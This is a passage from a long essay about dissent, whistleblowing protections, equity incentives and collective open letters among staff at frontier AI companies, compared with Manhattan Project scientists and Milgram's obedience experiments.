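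OpenAI denied this, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but it did not explain what the three had done. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers shared. The researchers may have been careless with information that would help an attacker, OpenAI may have used a vague rule against people it found inconvenient, or both.

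The three dismissed employees' colleagues at OpenAI cannot see the evidence either, and they have to decide what they can safely tell an outside evaluator such as METR. The three wrote that they feared the company's statements about their dismissal had weakened its culture of open disagreement. Even if OpenAI's reasons were good, a cautious employee may now tell METR less than the company would allow. Under the 2024 policy, the three should keep their vested shares but would normally lose their unvested shares, as if they had resigned.

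### Hubinger and Marks speak and stay

Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment, or making AI models do what people intend. In a public post, he called Coxon correct and estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who runs another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

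Both men still worked at Anthropic, and there is no public sign that the company punished them. Their case is hard to reconcile with the simple view that owning shares keeps employees silent, or with the assumption that anyone who believes the work may be catastrophic will leave.

Anthropic could tolerate these statements more easily than most companies could. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has himself given a 25% chance of things going very badly, so an employee who says 10% is less pessimistic than he is. Hubinger also revealed no secret. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, machine-learning researchers typically put a 10% chance on a catastrophe from losing control of AI, though with no ten-year limit. Hubinger's admission that there was no plan went further, since it concerned the company's own readiness, but it too was a general judgement and named no incident.

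The 2026 cases suggest that people at these firms can voice general alarm at fairly low risk, even while they hold shares, but that sharing details is much riskier. Sharma could not publish his documents, and OpenAI dismissed three people over how they had handled information. The sample is small, comes from two companies, and leaves out everyone who chose to say nothing. If the pattern holds, though, the public will hear much more about how worried researchers are than about their reasons.

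### What now protects or frees a dissenter?

Employees have more protection than Kokotajlo had in April 2024, but each measure deals with only part of the problem.

| Measure | Obstacle it removes | Obstacle it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 change to its exit terms | Losing vested shares for refusing to promise silence | Losing unvested shares; confidentiality |
| California's SB 53 | Retaliation against safety staff who report a grave danger to the authorities or inside the firm | Dismissal for telling journalists or outside evaluators |
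| The EU's reporting channel | Having no regulator to tell, or having to give a name | Uncertain protection for staff outside the EU |
| The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | None unless Congress passes it | All the present ones |
| Company reporting policies | Not knowing whom to tell | The company judges complaints about itself |
| Pledges to give equity away | Part of the personal gain from a high share price | The donor's causes still depend on that price |

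California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at companies that train the largest AI models. They may report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control.

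A company may not punish an employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates on it.

This would have helped few of the people described here. Coxon's fear that racing companies will cut corners is probably too general to count as a specific danger. If the reports are accurate, the three OpenAI researchers made their disclosures to the wrong kind of recipient. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that existing law protects Californian whistleblowers who go to the government or speak up internally, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He knew of no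 law that covered disclosures to an outside safety organisation and thought there probably should not be one, though he reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to fire the researchers.

Bullock's view has a good argument behind it, since companies could not protect their secrets if employees could lawfully hand them to any group that called itself a safety organisation. But outside evaluators such as METR may understand the evidence better than a state lawyer would, and the "right to warn" signers had asked for a channel that included an independent expert body. A law that named a few approved evaluators would meet much of the objection. For now, an employee with a serious concern has a legal reason to go to the government. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and risks the same week the company fired the researchers, so at least one official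 had cause to listen.

The European Union's AI Office opened a channel in November 2025 for people connected with an AI company to report suspected breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. They can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous, even when answering follow-up questions. The EU's general whistleblower rules were due to cover these reports from August 2026. Unlike SB 53, those rules also protect people who go public in some circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

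Most staff of OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, and many at Google DeepMind work in London. They can send a report to Brussels, but because they are outside the EU, they may not be able to use a European court to get their jobs back. They can report only breaches of the AI Act, so general fear about where the technology is heading does not qualify.

Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group of senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and two members of the House introduced a matching bill. It would protect people nationwide who report AI security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or serious dangers to public safety. It would cover dangers that are not already illegal, which answers part of the signers' complaint about ordinary whistleblower law. An employee who won a case could get their job back and double their lost pay. Neither chamber appears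 to have passed the bill by early December 2026. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

Even a strong federal law would protect only people who report something. A researcher who resigns only because they think the work is wrong would still lose every unvested share.

In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. The same month, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public, having admitted earlier that year that some of its severance agreements contained such terms. It also set up a way to report breaches of its safety policy anonymously.

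These channels are useful to employees who think the leadership does not know about a problem, but offer little to those who think it knows and has chosen to go ahead. Sharma left Anthropic even though he had worked on internal transparency there and was proud of the results.

The Anthropic co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares would leave each of them with about $4 billion at the listing price. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost a founder about $400 million personally, compared with $2 billion without the pledge, and the founder's chosen causes would receive $1.6 billion less. A founder who wants to fund medical research or AI safety therefore has as much reason as before to keep the price high, and may feel better about doing so.

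Ordinary staff face a similar problem. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match their donations. An employee who resigns early may therefore lose money for charity as well as for themselves, and could reasonably see that as a moral argument for staying. Employees also can't live on shares they have given away, so cash is far more useful than a pledge to someone in Kokotajlo's position. He had no salary from OpenAI when he refused to sign, and most of his family's wealth was at stake.

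### Bengio's appeal to leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton in 2018, published an appeal to staff, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio is a professor in Montreal and founded a non-profit AI laboratory, LawZero, in 2025, so he has shown that serious research is possible outside the companies. His appeal gives employees who have doubts a respected ally, but it does not compensate them for the unvested shares they would lose by leaving.

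Whether this is good advice depends on what safety staff achieve by staying. If Marks is right that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", the people developing those methods may be lending their reputations to products they cannot make safe. A safety team also reassures customers, regulators and new recruits. On this view, Hubinger's presence at Anthropic does some harm, and his public warnings may not make up for it.

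But outsiders depend on insiders for much of what they know. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it needed someone at OpenAI to answer its questions, and Korbak did. If the most worried employees all leave, less worried ones will make the decisions. Hirschman saw the same danger when the most demanding parents leave a bad school. Robert Wilson thought something similar had happened when Oppenheimer lost his influence and others moved in at once to take it.

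Bengio's advice looks strongest for people who have little say over what the company does and whose skills are hard to replace, and weakest for the few who can stop a launch or tell an outside investigator what went wrong. A single resignation, even if it is widely reported, is unlikely to change much at a company with more than 5,000 employees unless enough colleagues are ready to leave too.

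## When AI employees act together, what do they ask for?

At times, hundreds of AI company employees have together demanded the return of a dismissed chief executive, opposed military contracts or asked for a way to slow the whole industry down. Signing is less risky when colleagues sign too, so people may express views in these appeals that they would not voice alone. But the demands differ widely in how much granting them would hurt the signers.

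### OpenAI staff demand Altman's return

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors ran the non-profit that controlled the business, and their duty was to its mission, not to investors. By Monday, employees were signing a letter that told the directors to reinstate Altman and resign. The signers wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had jobs for all of them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts.

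This was a credible threat to leave, of the kind Clark, Golder and Golder describe. Microsoft said it would match the employees' pay, and their departure would have left little of the company for the board to govern. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that he had feared a mass departure. He tried to hire Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, partly to keep them from joining or starting a rival, according to Courthouse News.

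### Did the share sale influence them?

At the time, OpenAI was arranging a tender offer led by the investment firm Thrive Capital at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the figure from earlier that year. The press reported that weekend that the sale was in jeopardy, and it went ahead only after Altman came back. Any employee who hoped to sell shares had a strong reason to want him reinstated.

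Evidence that this reason influenced people is mostly anecdotal. In December 2023 Business Insider quoted an unnamed employee who did not think Altman was the best chief executive but pointed out that millions of dollars in equity were at stake. It also reported that long-serving staff with large holdings had organised the letter, and that some colleagues felt pressured to sign. At least one employee publicly rejected the claim about pressure.

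Some witnesses in *Musk v. OpenAI* gave sworn testimony that helps explain why the staff signed. In that lawsuit, Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's mission to enrich themselves. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict did not settle the question of the staff's motives.

Loyalty to Altman does not explain why the most senior employees signed the letter. One signer, Mira Murati, the technology chief who briefly replaced him, testified that he was "creating chaos" and at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Another, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had helped to remove him and had written a memo accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever testified that he signed to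 try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Saving the company would also preserve the value of its shares, including his own.

Distrust of the board probably mattered more to ordinary staff, who had heard very little from it. Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that she had heard reports that he and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. Her account is second-hand, and she was not a neutral witness. But if the reports were true, many employees heard Altman's side before they could judge the board's.

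These explanations are hard to separate because the value of each person's shares depended on what everyone else did. Once most colleagues had signed, anyone who held out risked owning shares in a company that had lost most of its staff. Altman's admirers, people who wanted to sell shares and people who feared a collapse all had reason to sign. Over 90% of the staff signed, which leaves few non-signers for comparison. The share sale probably strengthened support for Altman, but nobody has shown that it was decisive.

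The directors had not accused Altman of releasing a particular dangerous model, so the employees were not knowingly choosing money over safety. Still, they removed directors whose job was to put the mission first. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Any later board that wanted to halt a profitable product would know the staff could overturn its decision.

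### Google staff oppose Project Maven

In 2018, Google employees made a demand that went against their employer's commercial interest. The company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be "in the business of war". They asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

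That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Giving up the work cost shareholders very little. Google had told staff the contract was worth $9 million, and leaked emails suggested it might grow to $250 million a year. Even the larger sum was about 0.2% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue. Other contractors continued the project, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

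### The Department of War threatens Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" unless it withdrew some of its restrictions on classified work, according to Engadget. The label can stop military contractors from using a company's products in their work for the Department of Defense. Officials had generally used such measures only against suppliers linked to hostile foreign states. Hegseth also threatened to obtain the technology on his own terms under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry.

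Meanwhile, the Pentagon was asking Google and OpenAI to accept what Anthropic had refused. *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 employees of the two companies had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits by 26 February. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that the number later approached a thousand. The signers wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that a rival would give in. Reece quotes their argument that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

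Through the letter, employees of competing AI firms could find out within days how many people at the other company agreed with them. The letter's organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, verified that the signers were current staff. The Army had kept the atomic scientists from learning how many of their colleagues agreed with them when it stopped Szilard's petition from circulating at Oak Ridge.

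The signers did risk some money. If Google or OpenAI had refused the Pentagon, the company could have lost contracts or faced the same threat as Anthropic, and its shares might have lost value. But signing was safer than it looked, because Altman told his staff that OpenAI would draw the same red lines. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI soon made the agreement over which Caitlin Kalinowski resigned. OpenAI said it contained both limits. The letter may have made it harder to accept a deal without those limits, but it did not stop OpenAI from taking work that Anthropic had lost.

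The wartime government could pressure an individual physicist through the draft or, later, his security clearance. Hegseth threatened a company, which put the savings of all its employees at risk, including those who had nothing to do with military work. Such a threat gives employees a financial reason to urge their leaders to give in. Anthropic refused anyway, and its listing nine months later at more than $1 trillion suggests a fast-growing company could survive the designation.

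### The July 2026 appeal

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of competing firms published a joint appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

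The signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask the government to take control of AI development, or ask any company to slow down yet. Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted a neutral way to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

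The signers included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. By 2 August there were 1,324 names, according to Willison (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduced a count from the first evening:

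| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees listed on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

LinkedIn profiles give a rough count of a company's employees, but most staff clearly had not signed. They may have disagreed with the appeal, had other reasons not to sign, or not heard about it in time.

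A copy of the list saved on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatures, of which 267, just under a quarter, are anonymous. Two years earlier, all the then-current OpenAI employees who signed the "right to warn" letter withheld their names.

The signers' comments show how much they disagreed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think AI was yet advancing dangerously fast. David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, feared every future he could foresee without a negotiated slowdown soon. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted America to keep its lead. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build AI smarter than humans, without knowing how to control it, "insane and suicidal". People who wanted different things could endorse the same wording, as with the most popular option in the 1945 Chicago poll.

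Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording played down the danger. For example, he objected to the phrase "emerging risks" because it could mean either today's security problems or the replacement of humanity. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was necessary to get so many senior people to sign.

### What did the signers risk?

Most of them lost very little by signing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the appeal, and Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Their employees were therefore publicly agreeing with management. The appeal might have lowered share prices by making regulation more likely, but investors still valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion four months later.

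Jacob Coxon signed the appeal in July with more than 500 Anthropic colleagues and gave up no shares by doing so. When he resigned in September, he lost his entire unvested grant. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, also signed. There is no sign that signing contributed to her dismissal, and OpenAI supported the appeal, so it would have been an odd reason to dismiss her.

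Some critics suspected the signers of seeking rules that would protect their companies from competition, or of exaggerating what their products could do. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, replied that everyone he knew on the list was sincere (O'Callahan, 2026, *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*). He may well be right, but sincere people can also find it easier to support a measure when they have little to lose by it, as is likely with an appeal for rules that bind every company.

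### Why a shared rule costs shareholders less

Suppose a researcher holds $10 million of shares in an AI company, and the company stops developing new models for six months. Assume for simplicity that all its profits then arrive six months late, and that investors value money received in a year about 10% less than money received today. The delay alone reduces the value of the shares by about 5%. If competitors carry on, the company may also permanently lose customers to them.

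| What happens | Effect on the company's future business | Change in the researcher's $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Every company pauses for six months | None beyond the delay | Loses about $0.5 million |
| Only the researcher's company pauses | Rivals take a quarter of it | Loses about $2.8 million |
| Every company pauses, and the rules also keep out new competitors | It keeps a tenth that newcomers would have taken | Gains about $0.6 million |

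The percentages are invented, but the ranking of the first two rows holds whenever a company that pauses alone loses business to its rivals. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, commented on the appeal that there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". A shareholder would, however, lose a little in the first row and gain in the third.

The argument has limits. A permanent ban would wipe out most of the value that investors expect from future models, so a shareholder might prefer a short pause by one company to a shared rule with no end date. A rule that covered only American companies would leave them exposed to Chinese competitors. Alex Zhao of OpenAI feared that competition with China would push developers into excessive risks, and compared this to the Manhattan Project's decision to go ahead with its test despite fears that it would ignite the atmosphere. O'Callahan thought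 that an agreement with China would be very difficult but worth trying, and that America could monitor leading Chinese firms fairly easily as long as they kept publishing their models.

People with no financial interest also have good reasons to prefer a shared rule. If one careful company stops and its rivals do not, the public may be no safer. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break competition law. Stephanie Chan of Google mentioned this obstacle when she signed, and a government can remove it by changing the law. Lockwood quotes a passage from January in which Amodei wrote that he believed "the only solution is legislation". Someone worried mainly about extinction and someone worried mainly about their shares could both sign the July appeal. A signature is therefore much weaker evidence of a person's priorities than Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's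 exit agreement, which put most of his family's wealth at risk.

### What followed

The appeal gave the companies' leaders a proposal to take to Washington. Axios reported that Altman had talked with the White House about building tools to pace AI, and that he wanted the government to decide when to use them. On 12 September Amodei went further than the appeal by calling for companies to slow down. Cheng (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that he proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, setting common safety standards and limits on progress among companies in democratic countries, and cooperating with authoritarian governments where possible.

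On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on safety practices, but its commitments were voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It is hard to tell how much the July appeal contributed to any of this, because the Hugging Face break-in had also alarmed officials and executives.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but wrote that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". He argued that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic, which already used many of the testing practices it wanted the government to require of others. Karpf also doubted that the outside evaluators would stay independent. If they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk, he expected them to end up applying for jobs at Anthropic.

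Anthropic did later slow down on its own. On 30 November, 11 days after the listing, Amodei revealed that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to allow time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. He also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones.

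Under the table's assumptions, a six-week delay would reduce the value of a company's shares by about 1% if no customers left. Protecting a valuable model from theft is also in shareholders' interests. Even so, the delay is some evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept restraint that doesn't bind its rivals. It was also more than the July signers had asked of any company. Amodei still thought a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", and was still asking for legislation to make the other companies slow down.

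## Why did people carry on when their first reason had weakened?

Fear of a German atomic bomb brought many physicists into the Manhattan Project. By the end of 1944 American intelligence had found that Germany's project had made almost no progress, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat had left by then, but nearly everyone else at Los Alamos carried on, and many worked harder than before. Some AI researchers joined their companies for a similar reason, to stop less careful people from developing advanced AI first. They too have had to decide what to do when those rivals began to look less reckless.

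### From Germany to Japan

Military planners turned to Japan long before the scientists did. Makhijani (1995), in *"Always" the target?*, describes a meeting on 5 May 1943 of the committee that supervised the project. Most members favoured dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbour in the Pacific. If the bomb failed to explode, it would sink in deep water, and they thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn anything from a dud. Later that year the project chose the B-29 to carry the bomb, an aircraft the Air Force did not intend to use in Europe. In April 1945 General Groves wrote that the target had always been Japan.

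"Always" may be too strong, because in May 1943 the bomb was a distant prospect and the discussion was speculative, and that August the same committee worried that Germany might be the first to have a usable weapon. But the scientists knew nothing of these discussions. Hans Bethe, who had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Makhijani in 1995 that he was amazed, because until Germany surrendered he had believed it was the first target. Makhijani asks how many scientists would have left in 1943 if they had known. Perhaps very few would have, because they were still afraid of a German bomb, whatever the Army planned to do with an American one.

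The physicist Samuel Goudsmit led the scientific side of Alsos, the mission that followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German atomic research. He found that there was no German bomb, and told an Army major it was wonderful that America would not have to use its own. The major replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it. Lamperti (2012), in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, retells the story from Goudsmit's memoir and adds that the Army did not share the Alsos findings with Los Alamos, though people there learned the conclusion.

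By 1945 the scientists had a new reason to finish the bomb, which was to end the war with Japan and spare the soldiers who would otherwise have to invade. Some also had Japan's cruelty to prisoners of war in mind, as Rotblat recalled in his National Security Archive interview. But they were in a poor position to judge whether the bomb was necessary. At his 1954 security hearing, Oppenheimer testified that he and the other scientific advisers "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan" and had assumed an invasion was inevitable because officials had told them so (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). The scientists relied on the government for the military case against Japan, whereas the refugee physicists among them had worked out the German danger for themselves, from what they knew of fission and of their former colleagues in Germany, and had taken it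 to the government.

Officials wanted a working bomb to justify the project to Congress, and Germany's defeat did not weaken that reason to continue. The project had taken scarce materials and labour from the rest of the war effort, and Congress wanted to know why. A War Department official joked that if the bomb worked, Congress would investigate nothing, and if it failed, Congress would investigate nothing else. In March 1945 James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, gave Roosevelt a similar but serious warning.

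### Wilson's explanation

Oppenheimer testified that work at Los Alamos sped up after the German surrender because people were "still more frantic to have the job done". Robert Wilson was one of them. In *The Day After Trinity*, Jon Else's 1980 documentary, he says he would like to think that he would have stopped, thought it all over and walked away, and that, given everything he believed, he cannot understand why he didn't. He says that leaving "simply was not in the air" and that he and his colleagues behaved like automatons programmed for a single task. In a 1970 essay that Lamperti quotes, he had written that re-examining his involvement never occurred to him when Germany fell.

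That is hard to reconcile with the meeting Wilson had called a few months earlier to ask why they were still making a bomb. The meeting may have settled the matter for him. Oppenheimer had persuaded the group that the founders of the United Nations needed to know about the weapon, so Wilson already had another reason to go on when Germany surrendered. The group had also been discussing what the laboratory should do, which people can do without asking whether they themselves should resign.

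Wilson also seems to have experienced Germany's defeat mainly as a victory. His wife, Jane, remembered him throwing dustbins around in high spirits at their V-E (Victory in Europe) Day party. After Hiroshima he felt physically sick. If people were not thinking about leaving, one reason was that the Army had forbidden Rotblat to explain his departure. Wilson said he knew of nobody who had left, even though Rotblat had worked in his own group.

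Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's younger brother and a physicist on the project, remembered that most of the fervour for the bomb had come from hatred of German fascism, yet nobody slowed down on V-E Day. He did not think Japan was the reason they carried on. "The machinery had caught us in its trap," he said, and they were anxious to make the bomb work. He still thought that they had been right to start but that it would have been good to stop a little sooner, perhaps after V-E Day (*The Day After Trinity*).

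Wilson and Frank Oppenheimer were speaking 25 to 35 years later, and both regretted at least part of what they had done. Colleagues who thought the war with Japan was reason enough to continue had less to explain. Robert Krohn, another young physicist at Los Alamos, says in the same film that the troops waiting to land in Japan were happy about the bomb. Wilson's and Oppenheimer's accounts are good evidence of how the work felt, but they cannot show how many people carried on out of habit and how many because they wanted to end the war.

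### "Technically sweet"

Robert Oppenheimer gave another explanation at his hearing: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. People often quote the "technically sweet" remark as his verdict on Los Alamos.

Oppenheimer insisted that when his committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb in 1949, its main objection had been to the weapon itself, not to its chances of working. By early 1951 physicists had found a much better design. He testified that if the committee had known about it in 1949, he could hardly imagine its report having the same tone. By his account, a better design would have softened a moral objection, even though it made the weapon more likely to be built.

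He added that the atomic bomb had been the same, and that he did not think anybody had opposed making it. That overlooks Lise Meitner and Max Born, who had refused to take part. He also had a reason to exaggerate. His accusers said that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, so it helped him to say he would have supported a good design. But he had said something similar in his farewell speech at Los Alamos in November 1945, long before he had to defend himself. In the text published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, he lists the reasons people had given for their work, agrees with them, and then calls the bomb an "organic necessity" and says that a scientist cannot stop such a thing.

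Curiosity would explain why Germany's surrender in May 1945 made so little difference, since the physics was still just as interesting. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who did not work at Los Alamos during the war, says in *The Day After Trinity* that he too had felt the "glitter" of nuclear weapons, and that scientists find it irresistible. Curiosity explains less fully why people worked until they nearly collapsed, because a physicist who wanted only to know whether the bomb would work could have waited until after the war to find out.

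The committee also stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb simply because Truman decided to go ahead with it. Oppenheimer testified that the committee never again mentioned the moral and political issues or questioned the basic decision.

### What the obedience experiments found

Stanley Milgram did the best-known research on why people keep doing harm when an authority tells them to, at Yale in 1961 and 1962. He told each volunteer that the study was about how punishment affects learning. The volunteer acted as teacher and was told to give another man, the learner, an electric shock for every wrong answer, using 30 switches that went up in steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set prompts, starting with a request to continue and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." Milgram paid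 each volunteer $4.50 for coming and told him he could keep it whatever happened.

In the version that Milgram published in 1963, the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon fell silent. Of 40 men, 26 went on to 450 volts. Yale students whom he had asked beforehand expected about 1% to do so. He then changed the arrangements, with very different results:

| Arrangement | Went to 450 volts |
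|---|---|
| The learner is in another room and pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| The learner is in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The experimenter gives his orders by telephone | about one in five |
| Two fellow teachers, both actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Someone else presses the switches while the volunteer does another part of the task | 37 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 0 of 20 |

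Other researchers repeated the whole procedure in the 1970s, among them David Mantell in Munich and Mitri Shanab and Khawla Yahya in Jordan, and most of their volunteers also went to the end. More recent studies have usually stopped early, because the procedure distressed many of Milgram's volunteers. Jerry Burger, an American psychologist, stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. In his 2009 report, 28 of 40 people were ready to go further, compared with 33 of 40 in Milgram's equivalent version. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) also stopped at 150 volts, and 72 of 80 people got that far. These two studies suggest that people are still about as willing to obey in the early stages, but they can't show how many would go to the end.

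Milgram thought that people under authority stop feeling responsible and come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. This sounds much like Wilson's automatons. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that Milgram's volunteers carried on because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific goal, and believed they were helping with something worthwhile.

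Their best evidence concerns the four prompts. Only the last is a direct order, and in Burger's study nobody who heard it carried on. But perhaps only the most reluctant people reached the fourth prompt. So in 2014 Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney gave each group of volunteers just one of the prompts, in a harmless task that grew more unpleasant. The volunteers picked insulting words to describe groups of people, beginning with hateful groups and moving on to likeable ones. Those who were told that the experiment required them to continue went further than those who were told that they had no choice.

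Other evidence counts against Haslam and Reicher. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz (2017) studied recordings of 91 interviews that Milgram's team had conducted minutes after the experiment. The people who had continued to the end did not usually cite science as their reason. Many said they had thought the situation was basically harmless. People may not know or admit why they did something, but these explanations came sooner after the event than anything Wilson said about 1945.

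### From the laboratory to Los Alamos

Milgram's 65% figure is useless as an estimate of how many scientists would obey an immoral order, because the physicists' situation differed from that of his volunteers. The volunteers had known the experimenter for less than an hour and could hear the man they thought they were hurting. The physicists had chosen their work and had years to think about it, and their victims would be strangers in an enemy country, whom somebody else would kill.

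Milgram's variations on the experiment are more relevant. Most of his volunteers went to the end when they did one part of the task and someone else pressed the switch. Nearly everybody on the Manhattan Project likewise did one part of the work while someone else prepared to use the bomb. The variation in which fellow teachers refused suggests that a public explanation from Rotblat might have made a difference. Burger's results make this less certain, because Rotblat was only one person. When Burger's volunteers saw one other person refuse, 19 of 30 were still ready to go on, only a slightly smaller share than among those who saw no one refuse.

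Groves set the schedule and rejected changes that would have made the bomb more efficient but delayed it, and the soldiers in the laboratory had to obey orders. But nobody seems to have ordered Wilson to keep working when Germany fell. At Wilson's meeting, Oppenheimer gave reasons for continuing, and the group accepted them. Haslam and Reicher's account fits this better than Milgram's, because the civilian scientists admired Oppenheimer and believed in the war.

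Their account is also more useful for understanding AI firms, where managers can dismiss researchers but cannot make them stay. It would be surprising for so many worried researchers to remain in these jobs if people carried on mainly out of submission. If they carry on because they share the company's aims, a company that many staff joined to make AI safe could be especially good at keeping them at work.

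### The race argument, from someone who accepts the danger

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, moved in November 2025 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. His public essay explaining the decision conceded most of what the company's critics say. He thought AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might itself play a part in that. He also thought that no company had an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, and that the medical and economic benefits did not justify the risk. He believed a company could be justified in trying to build it only on the grounds that somebody else would probably build it anyway.

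From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The best outcome would be an enforceable agreement among all developers to wait until they know how to build superintelligence safely.
2. Until there is one, a company that stops does not stop the others. Some developers intend to press on whatever anyone else does, so a good example would not influence them.
3. A company with leading models can do things that outsiders cannot do as well. It can try out safety methods on the most capable systems, publish evidence of danger, set standards for the industry and support regulation with some authority.
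4. If it does enough of this, the good outweighs the harm it causes by speeding up the race.
5. Even if the company does more harm than good, a particular person's work there may still do good.

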